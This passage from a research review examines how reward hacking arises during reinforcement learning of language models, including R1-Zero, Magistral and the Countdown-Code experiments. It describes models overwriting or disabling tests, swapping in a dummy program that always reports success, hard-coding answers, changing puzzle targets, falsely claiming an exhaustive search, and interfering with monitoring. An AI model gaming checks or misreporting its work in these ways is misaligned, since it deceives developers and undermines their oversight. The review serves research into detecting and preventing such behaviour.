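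DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* describes human-written answers as poor training targets. A textbook solution, for example, goes straight from the question to the answer and leaves out the author's wrong turns and checks. Because probabilities sum to 1, SFT on such a solution lowers the probability of everything else the model might write at each step, including "wait, let me check that". RL then has fewer instances of checking to reward.

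DeepSeek says its study demonstrates this effect, but it reports no run that applied RL to a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Its evidence is that R1-Zero learned to reflect without examples. R1-Zero also beat the finished R1 on a few tests, such as a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1% against 78.8%), although the two models differ in much more than SFT. The argument applies less to R1's cold start, because the examples used there came from R1-Zero and kept much of that model's reflection.

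The exploration that DeepSeek wants to protect can lead to exploits as well as good reasoning. Human solutions rarely overwrite a test file, so a model fine-tuned on them should do so less often. If DeepSeek is right that SFT narrows what a model tries, a cold start on honest examples might reduce gaming along with useful discoveries.

### AI-written answers in pretraining data

DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero's exploration as "independent of human priors" is hard to accept in full, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Some of the web pages in the base model's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens contained answers from those models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose, even in the final phase of pretraining.

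If even 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens came from assistants' answers, the base model would have been trained on about 4.4 billion tokens of them, slightly more than R1's entire second SFT dataset. The 0.03% is illustrative, because DeepSeek gives no estimate. Equal amounts of text also wouldn't have equal influence, because pretraining mixes these answers with other web text, whereas SFT comes later and consists only of example answers.

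OpenAI trains its chat models partly on human preferences, so their answers reflect what evaluators like. A base model trained on enough of these answers could imitate their style without any cold start. DeepSeek also says that the mathematics and code in its pretraining data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning, and that this gave RL plausible solutions to select from. Web pages about programming presumably also include advice on getting tests to pass, some of it dishonest.

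### What base models do before any reinforcement learning

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) tested how much of this behaviour is present before RL. Six base models were given 500 competition mathematics questions: three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The models first received only the question, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer it or merely continued the text.

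The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer 100% of the time, as a chat model would. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's prompt, which presents the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored best on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, averaging 38.2%, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. The Qwen team had used question-and-answer pairs from chat models during pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the team joined each question to its answer as continuous text, which would make the base models resemble fine-tuned ones. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5. An experiment that compares RL on a Qwen2.5 base model with RL on a cold-started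 copy may therefore underestimate the effect of a cold start, because the base model may already have had some assistant training.

The researchers also searched for self-checking with a list of phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and used a language model to confirm the matches. Nearly all the base models checked their work, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which sometimes wrote "Aha!" in the middle of a solution. R1-Zero did so more often, so RL seems to have strengthened a habit that the base model already had. But in nearly half the cases that the researchers compared, R1-Zero's responses with self-checking were no more accurate than those without.

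In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the pretraining directly. They ran the same RL on three versions of Llama-3.2-3B, with a fixed rule as the grader, and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With added pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With further pretraining on joined questions and answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

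The version trained on joined questions and answers had the lowest score before RL and the highest afterwards. A model can evidently learn much that its score before RL doesn't reflect. Similarly, a base model that never cheats when researchers sample it could still have learned something about exploits from pretraining that RL later brings out. Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

They did find a bias in GRPO that could favour exploits. The original algorithm divides each output's contribution to the update by its length in tokens, so among outputs that pass, each token of a shorter one gets more weight. If a hard-coded program of 200 tokens and a genuine solution of 4,000 tokens both pass, each token of the hard-coded program gets 20 times the weight.

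Liu and colleagues propose removing both this division and the division by the group's standard deviation. The second change gives relatively less weight to an exploit that only one response in a group finds. Under standard GRPO, the only pass in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, which is 4.4 times the 0.88 that each pass gets when nine responses succeed. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.44, a ratio of 2.1.

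### Magistral: no reasoning examples, but an assistant to start from

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral. Mistral says it trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, with RL alone and no cold start, meaning that it did not first fine-tune the model on reasoning examples. Training began from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which was already an assistant, whereas R1-Zero's began from a base model.

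Programs graded the responses. A response in the wrong format scored 0, and one in the right format scored 0.1. A correct answer added 0.9, and using the same language throughout added 0.1. Mistral subtracted up to 0.1 for excessive length. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a reference. Code had to pass 20 randomly chosen tests, which were the same for every response in a group.

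Random tests make it harder to target a particular test, but some flawed programs will still pass. A program that fails 5% of the available tests would pass 20 randomly chosen ones about 36% of the time, if the pool is large. Mistral also tried giving partial credit for the share of tests passed. Training discarded less data, but the final score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 2% lower. Mistral suspects that partial credit may have rewarded incorrect solutions.

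Magistral Medium's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. *Magistral* reports no grader gaming, but it doesn't describe looking for any. Some exploits could raise the reward without being detectable from benchmark scores.

Mistral came close to running the missing comparison on a smaller model with 24 billion parameters. It trained one version with SFT on Magistral Medium's reasoning, one with RL alone, and one with SFT followed by RL:

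| Benchmark | SFT only (%) | RL only (%) | SFT, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

The cold start improved the final scores on mathematics and code. If it also led the model to solve more problems honestly during RL, exploits would have added less reward on those tasks. Mistral also observed that responses from the cold-started model varied much less, so it loosened the clipping rule to encourage exploration. This gives some support to DeepSeek's worry that SFT narrows exploration. *Magistral* compares the two versions that went through RL only on benchmarks. A count of the exploits in each would have shown how the cold start affected gaming in this case.

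### Olmo 3 RL-Zero: a base model with known pretraining data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, trained a set of models, called RL-Zero, that fit the stricter definition. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 applied RL directly to the Olmo 3 base model. It trained five versions, for mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat and a mixture of the four.

Ai2 wanted a base model whose pretraining data outsiders could inspect. Most RL research starts from models such as Qwen2.5, whose developers do not publish that data. If the data included the test questions, RL may only help the model recall their answers. *Olmo 3* cites findings that meaningless rewards can then raise scores as much as correct ones, which makes a rising benchmark score poor evidence that the grader was rewarding good work. To avoid this, Ai2 removed RL questions that overlapped with the pretraining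 data.

Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples and a round of preference training before RL. RL used a rule-based check for mathematics, test cases for code, programs that checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and a language-model judge for chat. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave each response a score from 0 to 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Researchers could train an RL-Zero model and a Think model with the same graders and questions, then compare how each one exploits a test suite and a judge. They could also search Olmo 3's pretraining data for assistant-style answers and descriptions of exploits.

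Ai2's discussion of reward hacking draws on runs that started from an SFT model, so it doesn't show how the RL-Zero models behaved. Training on only one type of task raised the training reward more than training on a mixture did, but performance on other evaluations was no better. For example, training only on precise instructions improved compliance but lowered scores from a chat judge. Ai2 suggests that mixing tasks may prevent some reward hacking. The lower chat scores are weak evidence of gaming, because ordinary forgetting could also cause them.

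### Exploits without demonstrations

In a 2026 experiment designed to produce gaming, researchers took two finished models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and trained them with RL on coding tasks they had left open to exploits. Some tasks came from existing collections such as SWE-bench, and others were new. Earlier experiments usually offered one to three exploits that worked on every task. In this experiment, many exploits were specific to particular tasks, so the models could not succeed everywhere by memorising a single trick.

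The researchers gave the models no demonstrations of cheating. Earlier experiments at Anthropic first trained a model on documents about the available exploits, but the researchers skipped this step too. Instead, they ordered the tasks to encourage exploration and changed the mixture as the models mastered some of them. They used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the models from moving away from their starting behaviour.

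Both models found their first exploits fairly easily and learned to use them reliably. Gpt-oss-120b overwrote tests, read the expected outputs from files, made programs exit early with a success code, and calculated answers before a timer started. In one environment where the researchers had tried to rule out overwriting tests and hard-coding answers, the model learned to replace the system's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success, so every test passed.

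In most rollouts where gpt-oss-120b used an exploit, it first reasoned about how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and considered ways to do so. Sometimes it tried an honest solution first and failed, which fits the idea that models turn to exploits when they can't solve a problem honestly.

Kimi K2.5 behaved differently. It mostly hard-coded expected outputs, and the researchers never saw it say it was going to cheat. It was initially less likely than gpt-oss-120b to exploit the environments, and in one environment it never found an exploit. But the researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for it, so what the models had learned before may not fully explain the difference.

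### How far the habit spread

The trained models attempted exploits much more often than the original models on tasks they had not seen, and succeeded more often. The new tasks included coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, and a chess game against a strong engine. In another task, the models had to speed up a set of calculations by obtaining more processors than they were supposed to have. They mainly found an exploit the researchers hadn't expected, which was to compute long results in advance and reuse them during the timed run.

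The transfer was uneven. In a maze task, the model could have found the reward function in a file and gamed it. It usually did not look, but it succeeded the few times it did. In other tasks, it tried the first exploit it thought of and stopped, or misjudged what would earn a reward.

The researchers also used six evaluations from Anthropic's earlier work to test whether the models misbehaved more widely, such as by committing sabotage, cooperating with malicious users or pretending to share their developers' goals. Scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with monitoring at both points. Tests of the models' character found problems at rates of only about 1%. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code.

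The researchers also tested whether rewarding a model for disobeying would make it worse in other ways. Partway through training, they added a strong instruction never to cheat. Exploits briefly became less common, then returned. After about 50 steps, the model cheated slightly more on the impossible coding problems but otherwise behaved much as before.

The researchers think the models probably learned a set of exploits rather than a general drive for reward. This seems at odds with Højmark and colleagues' finding that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat followed the grader's preferences very closely. However, those models were taught the grader's preferences, whereas these had to discover them. RL may teach a model to use information about a grader without teaching it to seek more. The researchers also caution that nearly all their tasks involved software and that longer or better-tuned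 training might have produced a more general habit.

### Why this does not settle the question of frequency

The 2026 experiment shows that gaming can develop through RL without demonstrations of cheating. It does not show that gaming can develop without a cold start. Moonshot had fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on responses from several earlier models, and gpt-oss-120b was already a finished reasoning model. Either might have learned exploits, or ways of reasoning about graders, before the experiment began.

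The pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model probably included many assistants' answers, but the model had not gone through SFT. The exploits that Thaman found in R1-Zero's runs are therefore better evidence that gaming does not require a cold start.

Gaming in models trained without a cold start doesn't show whether a cold start makes gaming more frequent. Measuring that effect would require comparing models that differ only in whether they had a cold start. R1-Zero, Magistral, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-120b also differ in their pretraining, tasks, graders and RL algorithms, any of which could affect gaming. The starting model may matter a great deal, since Khalifa and colleagues suggest that most instruction-tuned models trained directly with RL have no strong tendency to game.

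The apparent effect of a cold start on gaming also depends on when researchers measure it. Ai2 ran the same RL mixture on an SFT model and on one with additional preference training. The two ended with similar scores on a mathematics benchmark that RL targeted directly, but the preference-trained model kept its lead on a chat benchmark that RL did not improve. Exploits raise the reward, so gaming rates should converge more like the mathematics scores. A cold start might make a model cheat much earlier but leave its final rate of cheating about the same, provided a model without the cold start also finds the exploit.

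Chance could decide whether a model without a cold start discovers an exploit during RL. Suppose such a model finds an exploit once in 100,000 rollouts. A run of 170 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, produces 87,040 rollouts. The exploit would never appear in about 42% of such runs, and RL could reinforce it in the rest. These rates are illustrative, but they show how one run with a cold start and one without could differ purely by luck. To isolate the effect of the cold start, researchers would need to do several runs of each kind from a base model with known pretraining data, and count exploits throughout training.

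## Countdown-Code: a small share of cheating demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison than any developer has. They ran the same RL on the same models, with and without an earlier SFT stage, and counted how often each model cheated. They also varied the share of cheating examples in the SFT data. They could count cheating exactly because, in their Countdown-Code task, a program can check both whether a model received the reward and whether it solved the problem.

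### A puzzle with an editable test

Countdown is an arithmetic game. The player gets a few whole numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. Countdown-Code puts each puzzle into two short Python files. The solution file has the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression. The test file has a function that checks whether the expression uses exactly the given numbers, contains only arithmetic and equals the target. The model reads both files, writes out its reasoning and returns edited versions of both.

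The loophole is that training runs the test the model returned, not the original one. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. RL uses the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and the researchers compute the true reward only for evaluation. A rollout counts as cheating when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This definition slightly undercounts tampering, since a rollout in which the model disables the test but gives a correct expression counts as honest.

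In one published puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after contaminated SFT and RL, did not find it. The model wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, replaced the checking function with one that accepts anything, and left the expression empty. Its reasoning contains only one worked calculation, 96 − 83 = 13, so it had not searched exhaustively.

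Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, cheated on the same puzzle in another way. It reached 175, flagged a possible error in the puzzle, and changed the target in the solution file to 175. Its answer then passed the original test.

The instructions leave some room for argument about whether this is cheating. They ask for edited versions of both files, don't forbid changes to the test, and include the sentence "You will only be rewarded if the test case passes". A model could take that literally, although both tricks break the rules of the game. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used the same task but instructed models to return the test unchanged. The models still learned to cheat in more than 96% of outputs, so loose wording can't fully explain the cheating.

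### Why the filter kept the cheats

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solution traces from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Nothing in the task prompt suggested cheating, but when o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally changed the checking function or made it always return "true". The researchers kept the 15,599 traces with a proxy reward of 1, of which about 187 (1.2%) involved cheating.

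| Trace | Proxy reward | True reward | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Honest attempt without a solution | 0 | 0 | Removed |
| Successful cheat | 1 | 0 | Kept |
| Failed cheat | 0 | 0 | Removed |

The filter keeps traces with a passing verdict, so it can't remove successful cheats. It does remove traces in which the teacher, o4-mini, fails without cheating. As a result, o4-mini cheats in every remaining trace that lacks a correct solution. These cheats make up only 1.2% of the data, but a student model could still learn from them to change the test when it is stuck.

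The traces also included only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning. A summary can include the conclusion that a search failed but leave out the search itself. This may be how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to claim an exhaustive search it had not done, although the researchers did not test this.

Developers often filter recordings of coding agents in the same way. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes discarding runs that fail the tests as a standard method. The paper instead uses a language model to find the erroneous steps in failed runs and then masks those steps, as Z.ai did for GLM-5. This check covers only failed runs, so it misses cheating in runs that pass.

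Real agents also take shortcuts that pass the tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved the official fix for a bug from a project's Git history and copied finished code from build folders and parallel source directories. A filter based on test results would keep such runs. The developers deleted the leaked solutions, and isolated and restored the protected test files so that an agent's edits to them could not affect its score. Restoring the test file would also close the main loophole in Countdown-Code, but a model could still change the target.

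### Reinforcement learning with and without the examples

The researchers trained on the filtered traces for five epochs, so each student saw each cheat five times. They then ran GRPO for five epochs on 4,000 puzzles that had not appeared in SFT, with eight rollouts per puzzle. At 32 puzzles per batch, this comes to 625 steps.

The Countdown-Code experiments first applied RL without the SFT stage to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Some models can therefore learn this exploit without demonstrations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports that models began rewriting tests unprompted during RL on coding tasks.

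Khalifa and colleagues then gave the SFT stage to the models that had not cheated. All of them started RL with a cheating rate near zero:

| Model | Cheating during RL after contaminated SFT |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Peaked at 80–90%; 96.3% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 80–90%, after a slower rise |
| Qwen3-4B | Slower rise; eventually used the exploit |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Below 20% |
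| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero throughout |

The 96.3% figure comes from always choosing the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, the same model cheated 85.0% of the time. Most of the susceptible models were using the exploit within 100 training steps.

Even a starting rate "near zero" can give RL enough cheating to reinforce. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the SFT stage on Qwen3-8B with the original data and code and found cheating in 4.7% of outputs. At that rate, if rollouts are independent, about 32% of groups of eight would contain at least one cheat. Cheating was also about four times as common in the student's outputs as in its training examples. The student may have learned to cheat when stuck, and an 8-billion-parameter model gets stuck more often than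 o4-mini.

The exploit then spreads because disabling the test always earns the reward, while honest attempts sometimes fail. Cheating gains less for a model that already solves most puzzles, which could explain why the exploit took longer to spread in the Qwen3 models. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining emphasised mathematical reasoning more. Cheating still took over eventually in Qwen3-8B, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The true reward fell in both models as this happened, so they had stopped solving puzzles they could solve before.

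Two other teams found the same rise in cheating with contaminated data. Ward and colleagues found that plain RL led Qwen3-8B to disable the test in most outputs. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 10% cheating demonstrations from o4-mini. The model cheated little after SFT alone, but more than 96% of the time after RL. Their result is weaker evidence on whether demonstrations are needed, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is one of the two models that had learned to cheat under RL alone. It cheated about 60% of the time in Khalifa and colleagues' final evaluation.

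Damani and colleagues also tried to keep the model near its SFT starting point with a KL penalty, but cheating stayed above 96% at all three weights they tested: 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The penalty does little to discourage cheating because the SFT model already cheats some of the time. As a rough calculation, if it cheats 5% of the time, restricting it to its cheating outputs gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0, over a whole output. At a weight of 0.01, this subtracts 0.03 from a reward of 1.

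### Separating the cheats from the rest of the training

SFT on o4-mini's traces also taught the models a format and a way of reasoning, either of which might have helped them find the loophole during RL. Comparing models with and without SFT can't separate these effects from the effect of the cheats, because all three came from the same traces. Separating them would require a run on the same traces with the cheats removed. If cheating stayed near zero, the cheats would be the cause, but if it still rose, the format or the reasoning would be enough to cause it.

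Clean examples might protect a model from learning to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would be a good test of this because it found an exploit without help.

Khalifa and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated each run. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to reduce reward hacking, found that repeating runs with different random seeds was critical for judging these methods. Outcomes can vary widely between repetitions, and training collapsed in two of Ward and colleagues' three runs without any intervention. However, the gap between near zero and 85% or more is much larger than most differences that seeds could explain, and other teams have also seen cheating become dominant after contaminated SFT.

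Removing cheating demonstrations from SFT data may not remove the tendency to cheat. The post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that learned to cheat from data with no labelling errors. Half of the reasoning traces it analyses mention a test case, and 32% state an intention to pass the tests. A filter based on the true reward would keep such a trace if its final answer was correct.

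### Share or number of cheats

When cheats made up 1.2% of the SFT data, the smaller models mostly did not learn to cheat during RL. To test whether this was because the data had too few cheats, the researchers removed honest examples until cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. The smaller models then learned to cheat during RL, even at 5%.

All of these sets taught the same format and came from the same teacher, so the result suggests that the cheats themselves mattered, not only the SFT stage as a whole. If the researchers kept every cheat, the number stayed at about 187 while the set shrank from 15,599 examples to about 3,700, where cheats made up 5%. The share of cheats would then matter even with their number fixed. Honest examples probably weaken the cheats' effect on the model, and the smaller sets contain far fewer honest examples. Fewer honest examples could also leave a model worse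 at the puzzles, which would give it more to gain from cheating.

A 2025 data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues found instead that a roughly fixed number of harmful examples was enough, whatever the size of the dataset. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration. The tasks and training stages also differ, so neither result gives a safe threshold for a developer's cold start. For a practical estimate, a developer would need to know the share of cheats on the hard problems as well as the average share.

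### The students copied the teacher's exploit

The form of the cheating is separate evidence that the SFT examples passed it on. The researchers classified the successful cheats of two models at the end of training:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, contaminated SFT then RL | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the test file | 100% | 0% |
| Removed the check | 99.97% | 0% |
| Changed the target | 0% | 100% |
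| Changed the input numbers | 0% | 6.8% |

The model trained on demonstrations used o4-mini's trick almost every time, while the model trained without them found its own trick without changing the test. These are different models, so the table can't prove that SFT caused the difference, but the result is what one would expect if the first model learned its exploit from the demonstrations and the second discovered its own.

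Random sampling also affected the two models differently, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating rate by 11 points and leaving the other's almost unchanged. Khalifa and colleagues think that SFT followed by RL had narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to a single form.

Ward and colleagues found that SFT can pass on several tricks at once. After SFT and before RL, Qwen3-8B disabled the test in 2.0% of outputs, removed only the rule about using each number once in 1.6%, and substituted an easier puzzle in 0.8%. Without intervention, RL mostly amplified disabling the test. The researchers then penalised that trick alone, using a detector that did not cover the other two. The model stopped disabling the test but removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of outputs, which the detector missed.

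The model was already using the second exploit before RL began, at nearly the same rate as the first. Once the first stopped earning reward, ordinary reinforcement was enough to increase its use of the second. The switch therefore doesn't require a determined search for reward, although it looks like one.

### Hard-coded answers on HumanEval

Khalifa and colleagues tested four models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to see whether the cheating extended beyond arithmetic. They showed each model up to three tests per exercise and hid the rest. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each solution involved cheating, such as copying expected values from the visible tests.

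After RL, Qwen3-8B cheated in about 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 12–17%. The study reports these rates inconsistently, at one point giving 10% for Qwen3-8B, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

When asked for a function that sums squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the first visible list, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote code that returned 1 for every input and added a comment about making the test pass. Both models cheated without altering the test file, so the behaviour had spread beyond the exact trick in the SFT data.

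Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval result is surprising because the model had barely cheated on Countdown-Code. Among its HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the share judged to be cheating rose from 0 to 56% after SFT, then fell to 41% after RL. The researchers warn that this share can be based on very few solutions. If the result is reliable, though, a model that rarely cheats on the training task can still have learned to cheat from the demonstrations.

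On LeetCode problems, which are harder, the corresponding share for Qwen3-8B rose from near zero to 17% after SFT and 45% after RL. For the other two models reported, it stayed around 7–8% after SFT. The researchers note that some solutions that passed only the visible tests had ordinary bugs and did not count as cheating.

It is hard to judge how far the cheating transferred and how far the models were giving a familiar response to a familiar prompt, because the HumanEval version kept the two-file format and the sentence about being rewarded only if the test passes. The researchers report results for the original models and for the models after contaminated SFT and after RL. Running the same test on a model trained only on honest traces would show how much of the increase came from the cheating traces and how much from training on that format.

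### Suppressing the exploit during reinforcement learning

The inherited exploit was fairly easy to suppress once the researchers knew what it was. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they tried two instructions that forbade changing the test, and penalties that reduced the reward for cheating by 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Each of these kept cheating below 20%.

The true reward, which measures honest solving, collapsed to zero under the stricter instruction and settled at around 40–50% under the milder one. With penalties, it recovered and kept improving. A cheat still earned something under every penalty, but a correct solution now earned more. However, the penalty depends on the true reward, which a developer usually doesn't have.

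Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the loophole and invites the model to exploit it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in nearly every training rollout. When the researchers removed the invitation, cheating almost disappeared, so in this case at least, RL had tied the exploit to the invitation.

Damani and colleagues multiplied the proxy reward by a second score from a discriminator, a model trained to tell the demonstrations from the student's outputs. The reward was higher when the student's output resembled a demonstration. Cheating rose briefly at around step 30, then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy climbed from 20% to 60%. The researchers think that the discriminator began classifying cheats as the student's work once they became common. A version trained on the true reward from the same contaminated start did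 slightly better. So the model could still learn to solve puzzles honestly after training on the contaminated examples, and the flawed grader was also necessary for cheating to take over.

### How far the result reaches

All eight models were small, and larger ones could react more or less strongly. Among these eight, the strongest effects appeared in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But those models were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, while the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models had all their weights updated, so size and training method changed together. Llama-3.1-8B also had LoRA training and the same data, but it barely cheated on the puzzles.

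Most of the starting models were already instruction-tuned, and some of these had probably also been trained on reasoning examples. "RL alone" here therefore means RL without the extra SFT on puzzles. This earlier training limits what the experiment can establish about a cold start on a base model. A base model might be slower to copy the exploit because it follows the format less reliably, or quicker because it has no earlier training in honest answers to compete with the new examples.

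The SFT data also matched the RL task exactly. The students were trained on one kind of puzzle with one kind of test file, then given the same files in RL, where the same trick worked on every puzzle. A developer's cold start covers many subjects, and an exploit in it might work on only a few RL tasks or on none. o4-mini's trick would not work against hidden tests or a rule that compares two numbers. The findings apply most directly to coding agents that can edit the files that determine their score.

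Whether learning one exploit leads to using others may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these, Qwen models used exploits they hadn't been trained on more often only when explicitly asked to hack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. Most of the models that cheated on Countdown-Code were Qwen models, so their results may understate how broadly cheating can spread.

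None of this shows that the students acquired a disposition to please evaluators. The prompt already states the condition for the reward, and a student can copy "when stuck, change the test" as a routine, just as it copies the teacher's headings. To detect a wider disposition, researchers could use the belief-swapping method of Højmark and colleagues, or give the model a task whose grader has no test to disable.

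Wang, Shi and colleagues (*OPD Before RL*, 2026) studied a language model grader that scores science answers against a rubric. They fine-tuned student models on answers that a teacher model had written while seeing the rubric, then trained the students with RL. After 600 steps, simple text matching flagged 75.2% of the answers for containing references to the rubric or praise for their own correctness, structure or length. One answer that received full marks included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria.

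When the researchers told the same judge to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With a different warm start, in which student models wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's token probabilities, text matching flagged only 1.7%, and the score barely changed. The flagged shares don't include a model without a warm start. The comparison suggests that an SFT set can lead to gaming even if nobody put a cheat in it, when the teacher could see the grader's criteria while writing the answers.

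## Other experiments that change the model before reinforcement learning

In Countdown-Code, the models saw worked examples of cheating before RL. Other researchers have changed the starting model by raising or lowering the probability of a single output, by having it read about exploits without seeing them used, by having it practise exploits, or by training it in a way that may have narrowed its range of answers.

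### Rewarding a film quotation

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a task with no loophole to measure how the result of RL depends on the starting model. The model earned a reward of 1 if its output contained a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. Before RL, they made two altered copies of each model. They fine-tuned one on film quotations, 20% of which were the target quotation, and trained the other to be less likely to produce it.

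The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation:

| Model | Unaltered: before RL (%) | Unaltered: after RL (%) | Fine-tuned on the quotation: before RL (%) | Fine-tuned on the quotation: after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

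The copies trained away from the quotation never produced it, before or after RL. The unaltered Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly, so fine-tuning did not change its final result, whereas it made nearly all the difference for Qwen2-1.5B. A supervised stage changes the final outcome mainly when the model would not have learned the behaviour from RL alone in the time available. Clay and colleagues describe the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure, but its rate rose about twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run.

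There is no fixed starting probability above which RL learns a behavior and below which it doesn't. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved 3.92% of the time, close to Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the quotation. Its success rate rose to only 10.2% when just the right answer was rewarded, but to 92.2% with partial credit for five intermediate results.

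Partial credit matters for gaming because a model can build some exploits in steps. If a grader rewards each test passed, hard-coding the output of one test raises the reward, and hard-coding the next raises it again. A model could therefore end up hard-coding every answer even if it never did so at the start. An attempt to disable a test file gets no reward until it works, so RL is less likely to find that exploit unless the starting model already tries it.

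Clay and colleagues also trained models with a grader that gives random scores, starting from three stages of Olmo 3: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after preference training. On a broad mixture of prompts, all three models' outputs became more random, but each extra stage of earlier training delayed the change. The SFT model's benchmark scores collapsed at around step 400. Earlier training seems to slow the effect of a bad grader but not prevent it.

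The quotation task leaves out one feature of gaming, which is competition from honest solutions.

### Which exploit comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) applied the same idea to real exploits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer matched the reference. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The study covered 14 such patterns and seven judges.

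Without intervention, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of these patterns. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that a pattern's frequency would not depend on how much the judge favored it.

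Before RL, they calculated each pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256), $p$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about three rewards per step.

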